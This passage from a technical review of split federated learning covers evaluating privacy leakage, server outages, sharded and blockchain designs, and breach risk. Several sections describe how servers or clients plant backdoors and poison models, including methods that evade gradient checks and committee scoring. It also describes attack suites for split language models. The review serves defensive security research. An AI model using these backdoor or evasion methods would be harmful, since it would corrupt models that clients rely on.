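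A strict rule for combining results can also hide a leak. In a later trial of seven redesigned defences, a working probe for the type of the next byte beat its control by about 0.10 to 0.11 on all seven, well above the limit of 0.02. Three still received an overall verdict of "undetermined" because a different probe had narrowly failed its checks in some runs.

Politis and Pappas also reject the use of near-zero estimates of mutual information as proof of privacy. A common estimator trains a function $T$ of the records $X$ and the messages $Z$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

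$$L_T = \mathbb{E}[T(X,Z)] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(X,Z')}\big] \le I(X;Z),$$

where $Z'$ is a message drawn independently of $X$. If $T$ is always zero, $L_T$ is $0 - \log 1 = 0$, even when the client sends its records in plain text. With 256 equally likely symbols, the true leakage would be 8 bits per symbol.

Politis and Pappas also wrote the decoy-gradient study and the GPT-2 study, and all the cases come from their research programme. They selected the cases after they knew the results, so the tally is not evidence of how often other researchers make these mistakes.

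Independent work supports the general point, mostly outside split training. Aerni and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, adapted a membership inference attack to five published defences and aimed it at the most vulnerable records. They found about ten times the leakage that the standard evaluation showed. All five defences did worse than ordinary training with noisy gradients, even though the noise was too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee. Smith and colleagues, at Dartmouth, also studied finished models. Dong and colleagues, and Fan and Wang, tested split language models, but only while the models answered prompts. Alkharsh and colleagues, at Newcastle, provide the closest independent evidence on split training itself.

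### Stated aims and evidence in 29 systems

Alkharsh and colleagues devote most of their review to auditing 29 systems in which another party does some or all of the data owner's share of federated training. In 19 of them, including SplitFed, the owner still does part of the work. The reviewers compare what each system is meant to protect with the evidence its designers published.

The systems usually protected one kind of message, and the evidence rarely covered everything the other party could collect. Nine systems had a full test against a named inference attack, and two had a partial one. Three had a full analysis of privacy over repeated or linked rounds, but only one system had both the full test and the full analysis. SplitFed has the analysis but no test against a named attack. In 21 systems, separate parties do the training and the averaging, and only one of those systems accounted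 for collusion between them.

Alkharsh and colleagues do not treat a missing report as evidence of a leak, and they say that their findings do not estimate how common the gaps are across the field. They also warn against adding up different kinds of evidence, because a proof about one message and a failed attack on another do not guarantee privacy for the whole exchange.

### What LLM-Attack Suite standardises

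*LLM-Attack Suite*, which Politis and Pappas released in October 2026, is an attempt to make such tests comparable. Each test must record the model and its defence, the attacker's position, observations, knowledge and budget, the text used, the measure of success and the controls. The software captures the messages once and runs every compatible attack on the same recording. It saves the predictions so other researchers can rescore them without retraining the model.

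To pass the token test, a defence needs at least three runs with different random seeds, and the strongest attack must stay within the one-point limit used in the decoy study. The defence also needs a linked test in which an attack of the same kind succeeded against the undefended system. Without that control, the verdict is "insufficient evidence". A separate coverage report lists the untested threats.

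A control can still qualify under these rules even if its attack recovered very little, because scores include a margin for statistical error that is large in small samples. Someone therefore has to inspect the actual figures. In the suite's own comparisons on GPT-2, none of the four attacks that Politis and Pappas compared was best in every setting, which is a reason to run several. *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), an independent benchmark, covers five attacks and nine defences for split language models, and tests attacks at the model's head, its tail and both together.

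### A protocol for testing a federated split system

SplitFed has two servers, so a privacy test of only one can miss leakage to the other.

1. **List every channel for both servers.** Include the timing and length of messages as well as their contents. Add what the two servers could learn together, and what either could learn with the help of a client. Mark any channel without a working test as untested.
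2. **Set the attacker's knowledge.** Give the main server the averaged client-side weights, since any one client could supply them, along with auxiliary data and a full description of the defence except for its secret keys. Weaker attackers can follow, to show which assumption the protection depends on.
3. **Run an undefended control.** Use the same attack on the same records with the defence switched off. If it fails there, the result is undetermined. Plant leaks of known size to find the smallest one the test can detect, and shuffle the labels to check for false alarms.
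4. **Attack adaptively.** Retrain decoders on the defended messages, include the defence in any search for the input, and try several loss functions and learning rates. Use the messages from every round, and regularise the solution if combining them makes the results worse.
5. **Report leakage per item and per record beside accuracy.** For text, that means tokens, names, numbers and whole passages, with the worst record shown separately. An attack that rebuilds none of 300 records could still succeed on about 1% of records, at 95% confidence. Measure accuracy on the real task and compare it with that of a client training alone. In one of the campaigns that Politis and Pappas re-examined, the client did better without the server in all six comparisons. In one model from the same campaign, the loss rose by only 0.034 nats, within the limit, while the share of answer tokens it predicted correctly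 fell from 34.8% to 18.2%.

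## Single point of failure: outage, tampering and breach

A server can harm its clients without learning anything about their records. Researchers often call the server in federated or split learning a single point of failure, a term that covers several risks that need different remedies. An outage can stop training, a corrupted server can spoil the model for everyone who uses it, and one breach can expose every client's activations.

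### When the main server goes down

In ordinary federated learning, a server outage mostly causes delay. Every client has a recent copy of the whole model, which it can keep using and training on its own data. Any machine that can compute an average can take over from the failed server, starting from a client's copy.

A SplitFed client has only part of the model. Without the main server, it can still compute activations, but it can't turn them into predictions or get a gradient to learn from. Al Asif, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *SuperSFL* that standard SplitFed training "stalls completely" when the server is unreachable. If the model stays split after training, an outage also stops the clients' predictions.

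If the main server also loses its storage, the clients cannot rebuild the model, because nobody else has the server's layers. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) used a small image network whose layer sizes imply 320 weights on each client and 421,322 on the server.

The aggregation server is much easier to replace than the main server. Every client receives the averaged client-side model each round, so any of them could pass it to a new aggregation server. Until then, clients could keep training with the main server, although their copies of the client-side model would diverge.

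The usual protection against a server outage is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. *Flotilla* (2025) describes a system for ordinary federated learning and tests it by killing the server after every five rounds and restarting it from its saved state, either on the same machine or on a second one. Accuracy progressed much as it did in a run without failures. Finishing the round interrupted by the last failure took about 171 seconds more.

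Checkpointing is a little harder in SplitFed because the two halves of the model have to match. Suppose the main server restores its layers from round 40 while the clients continue with theirs from round 45. The server's layers would then receive activations from client layers they were not trained with. Saving both halves at the end of the same round avoids this. A standby server also has to be as trustworthy as the one it replaces, because it receives every client's activations once it takes over.

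Al Asif and colleagues reduce clients' dependence on the main server. Each client attaches a small classifier to its last layer and normally combines that classifier's gradient with the one from the server. If the server doesn't respond within a set time, the client trains on only its own gradient and rejoins when the connection returns. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Rounds with gradients from the main server | 100% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
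|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 86.4% |

In simulations, losing the main server for half of the rounds reduced performance by about 2.5 points. The method still needs an aggregation server to combine the clients' layers.

### Failures on the client's side

An unreliable connection between a client and a working server is a much smaller problem than a server outage. *Optimizing Split Federated Learning with Unstable Client Participation* compares three such connection failures, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with five of 100 clients taking part at a time. Failing to upload activations does the most damage, because neither half of the network learns from that batch. Failing to exchange weights with the aggregation server does less, and failing to download the gradient does the least, since the main server has already updated its own layers.

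The proposed remedy is to choose clients partly by reliability and to scale up the updates of those that often drop out. If a client's uploads arrive only half the time, the server doubles each update that arrives, so the client's data has its full influence on average. This cannot make up for a server outage, because no updates arrive to be scaled up. The analysis also finds that training converges better when clients hold fewer layers, but activations usually leak most in that case.

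### Backdoors planted by the server

A corrupted main server could ruin the model by returning random gradients, but the clients would soon notice that the model didn't work. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. A model that reads medical scans might, for example, label every scan with that mark as healthy.

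Attackers usually plant backdoors by altering the training data, which a split learning server does not have. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) tested two ways for the server to plant backdoors without access to that data. The best attempt reached a 100% success rate on MNIST, but most had little effect once clients kept more layers. They concluded that split learning is highly resistant to such attacks.

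Later work contradicts that conclusion. The newer attacks use auxiliary data to train a substitute for the client's layers, as the passive reconstruction attacks do, so the server can estimate the activations a triggered image produces at the cut. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates above 90% on three image datasets using at most 2,500 auxiliary images. *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) tested four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attacked the U-shaped split, where the server has no labels.

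| | Type of split | Share of triggered images that got the attacker's answer | Effect on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajalli and colleagues | Basic | Up to 100% on MNIST, low in most other tests | Small in most tests |
| Yu and colleagues | Basic | 92.8% on MNIST, 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST, 91.8% on CIFAR-10 | Described as limited |
| Xi and colleagues | Basic | 78–99% on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of 84.2–86.3%, against 87.2% without an attack |
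| Pu and colleagues | U-shaped | 75–100% on the same three datasets | At most 1.18 points lost |

Results differ on how easily clients can detect Yu and colleagues' attack. When Xi and colleagues ran it with their own network, it still planted the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 10% and 57%, which any client would notice. The attack may depend heavily on the settings, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival method carefully.

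Pu and colleagues' attack is the hardest to catch because the server follows the protocol throughout training. The server saves the activations from the last pass and alters its own layers afterwards, so checking the gradients for signs of hijacking cannot reveal the attack. Adding noise to the training images didn't reliably help. At the lower of two noise levels on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed the same on one network, fell from 79% to 71% on another and rose from 81% to 87% on the third, while the noise lowered accuracy by up to four points.

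These tests used small images, and a real attacker would also have to get a triggered input to the finished model. A server that still takes part in predictions hardly needs a backdoor, at least in the basic split, because it computes the answer and can return any result. Backdoors are more of a threat to clients who run the finished model without the server. They would be running layers they never saw during training, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

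### Screening out poisoned clients

Clients can also sabotage the model, and the usual defences rely on a server to stop them. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) assumed an honest server and had 20 malicious clients out of 100 send altered weights for averaging. The aggregation server used a trimmed mean as a defence, discarding the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging the rest.

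With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by about 9 points when clients held the smallest of three portions of the network and by 41 points when they held the largest, compared with 49 points in ordinary federated learning. A client with fewer layers has fewer weights to tamper with, so shallow cuts protect the model against this attack even though they expose the data more.

Trimming requires the aggregation server to see each client's weights, so it conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides them. Trimming also depends on an honest server, because a corrupted one could discard the honest clients' values and keep the poisoned ones.

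Malicious clients can also poison the activations they send to the main server. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro et al., 2025) proposes a defence against backdoors that clients plant in split learning. *SecureSplit* (2026) tests another, in one experiment with three of eight clients malicious. In its CIFAR-10 tests, one rival defence let attacks succeed more than 95% of the time once 3% of the activations were poisoned. In SplitFed, any filter on activations has to run on the main server, where they arrive, so clients would be relying on that server to keep out backdoors it could plant itself.

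### Sharding SplitFed and replacing the aggregation server

Sokhankhosh and colleagues propose two designs that spread the servers' work. Their sharded version divides the clients into groups, called shards, each with its own main server. Each shard trains as an ordinary SplitFed system for several rounds, then sends both halves of its model to a single aggregation server, which averages the models from all the shards and starts the next cycle.

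Sharding divides the computation among several main servers, so each handles fewer clients. It also addresses an imbalance in SplitFed, where the server's layers receive many more updates than any one client's layers, because averaging the shards' server-side layers smooths out those updates. But the aggregation server now holds the complete model and is still a single point of failure.

The second design replaces the aggregation server with a blockchain, a ledger that many machines copy and extend by agreement, which makes old entries hard to rewrite. Smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger, handle coordination.

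1. The AssignNodes contract chooses a main server for each shard and assigns clients to it. The choice is random in the first cycle. Later it favours participants with good scores, but nobody may be a main server twice in a row.
2. Each shard trains for several rounds. Its main server and its clients then write their weights to the ledger.
3. The ModelPropose contract collects these models and distributes them to the main servers, which together form a committee.
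4. Each committee member tests the other shards' models on its own data and reports the loss.
5. The EvaluationPropose contract takes the median of the scores for each shard, ranks the shards and selects the best $K$. Their average becomes the new global model.

The median keeps a minority of dishonest members from deciding the outcome. In a committee of six, each model gets five scores. If three honest members report losses of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35 and two dishonest ones report 5, the median is 0.35, close to the true loss. With three dishonest scores, the median would be 5 and the committee would reject a good model.

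Sokhankhosh and colleagues tested the designs on Fashion-MNIST with 9 and 36 participants. The table shows the 36-participant test, in which the sharded designs used six shards of five clients each. In the poisoning attack, 47% of the participants were malicious, and in the blockchain design they also voted for the worst models whenever they served on the committee.

| | Test loss, no attack | Test loss, poisoning attack | Average time per round |
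|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning | 0.456 | 0.981 | 37.6 minutes |
| SplitFed | 0.430 | 0.872 | 37.2 minutes |
| Sharded SplitFed | 0.296 | 1.010 | 5.5 minutes |
| Blockchain SplitFed | 0.339 | 0.325 | 33.7 minutes |

The results include losses but no accuracy figures. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a value of 0.325 means the model typically gave the right class a probability of about 72%, and 0.872 means about 42%. Sharding alone made rounds nearly seven times faster but left the model slightly more vulnerable to poisoning than plain SplitFed. The blockchain version lost most of that speedup, but the attack did not harm its model.

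The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. All the participants were processes on one computer, so the times do not include real network delays. Each participant held 6,666 images, so 36 participants held about 240,000, four times the size of the Fashion-MNIST training set. Many images must therefore have appeared in several participants' data, and committee members may have scored models on images those models had trained on.

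The experiments also broke the design's security rules, which require at least four honest members in a committee of six and a $K$ below half the number of shards. With six shards, $K$ was three, exactly half. If 17 of 36 participants are malicious and the first committee is random, the chance of at least four honest members is about 39%. The good result may have depended on a lucky first draw, or on the scoring removing malicious participants in later cycles.

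The tests also did not include a main server that plants a backdoor. The committee would probably miss a backdoor, because it scores models on ordinary images, where the attacks by Xi and colleagues and by Pu and colleagues barely change performance.

The blockchain design clearly improves resilience to outages. If one shard's main server fails, its five clients stall but the other shards continue. The ledger holds every shard's weights from the last completed cycle.

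### Chains of servers and networks without one

*Split-n-Chain* (Sahani and Sengupta, 2025) divides the model into more pieces. Clients take turns to train. A client runs the first layers, several intermediate machines run the middle ones, and a terminal machine belonging to the company that owns the model runs the last. Each intermediate machine gets a share of the weights based on how fast it solves a set of test puzzles. No machine has the whole network.

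Every machine posts a signed fingerprint of each output and gradient to a blockchain. If the loss looks suspicious, the model's owner can look up which machines took part in that stage of training. An auditor can use a fingerprint to prove what a machine sent, but would need the machine's inputs and weights, which are not on the blockchain, to check that it computed the result correctly.

To discourage tampering, a payment scheme pays the intermediate machines only if the training loss falls below a threshold, and it pays more to those with more weights. This deters crude sabotage, but a backdoor would leave the loss low, so a machine that planted one would still be paid.

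The system reached a validation loss of 0.139 on MNIST with two intermediate machines and 0.132 with three, when each part ran on its own computer in a local network. Training took 74 and 97 seconds, respectively. Setting up the chain took 640 and 770 seconds, compared with 127 and 141 seconds when every part ran on one machine. Sahani and Sengupta attribute the increase to the delay in sending messages between computers. The client held 50,140 of the network's 55,818 weights, which left few for the other machines.

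A chain of machines is more fragile than a single server because training stops if any machine fails. If three intermediate machines and the terminal machine each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all four are working only $0.99^4$, or about 96%, of the time. The client also sends its activations and labels to the next machine in the chain, which can attack them just as a main server could.

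Other designs remove the single central server from ordinary federated learning. *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2026) uses several servers, each with its own clients, and proves that the servers' models converge to nearly the same result. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2025) tests a system with up to 1,000 participants and no server. The system reached its target accuracy 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than conventional decentralised methods and sent at least 15.8 times less data.

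In peer-to-peer training, clients average their models directly with their neighbours'. Milasheuski, Nicoli and Savazzi (2026), in *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST with networks of 8, 32 and 77 clients. Clients that trained alone averaged 61 to 66% accuracy. Those that sent their models to all their neighbours reached 86% in the smallest network and 77% in the largest. Sending to only half the neighbours, chosen by their position in the network, halved the traffic and lowered accuracy by about two to four percentage points.

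These systems exchange complete models, so every participant must be able to train one. This excludes the clients that need split learning because their devices are too weak, and a split design still needs someone to run the server's layers. Peer-to-peer training also sends model updates to other clients instead of a server, and those updates can reveal training data to whoever receives them.

### Does decentralising reduce leakage?

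Even a short breach of a SplitFed main server can be serious. Clients send activations for every record on every pass over the data, so an intruder who is present for one pass can copy them all, along with the labels in a basic split. If the server keeps old activations, the intruder gets those as well. Clients can ask the server to delete old activations, but they can't check that it did.

Spreading clients over several servers limits how much one breach exposes but makes a breach somewhere more likely. If five servers each handle a fifth of the clients and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach during training, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The expected share of clients exposed is $5 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{5}$, or 5%, the same as for one server with the same breach risk.

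| | One server | Five servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 5% | 23% |
| Clients exposed by each breach | All | One fifth |
| Expected share of clients exposed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that every client is exposed | 5% | 0.00003% |

Decentralising nearly eliminates the chance that every client is exposed at once, but an individual client's risk stays at 5%. The benefit depends on the servers being independent, and if they all run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all five. Smaller operators may also have weaker security. If each of the five servers had a 10% chance of a breach, the expected share of clients exposed would double to 10%, and the chance of at least one breach would be 41%.

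The calculation also assumes that each client stays with one server. If clients rotate among all five and the servers keep what they receive, any single breach exposes some activations from every client, so each client's risk of exposure rises from 5% to 23%. The blockchain version of SplitFed rotates clients in this way, and its main servers are other participants. If assignments were random, one curious participant among 36 would receive activations from about half of the others over 30 cycles.

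That design also gives the main servers more information than they have in plain SplitFed, because each committee member receives the weights of every client, including those whose activations it has just processed. A main server could otherwise get those weights only by colluding with the aggregation server or a client, and having them makes reconstruction easier. The extra copies of the ledger protect against an outage but give an intruder more places to steal from, and because the ledger keeps old entries, access to any one copy also exposes the weights from every earlier cycle.

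Moving the server's layers onto the ledger would make the problem worse. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) notes that every validator, a machine that checks new entries, re-executes each transaction. A smart contract that ran those layers on readable activations would therefore expose them to every validator, and the repeated computation would take a great deal of computing power.

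Any machine that runs the server-side layers on readable activations can attack them, and adding more such machines does not prevent this. Secret sharing between two servers lowers the risk because an intruder would have to breach both. If each server has an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance that both are breached is 0.25%.
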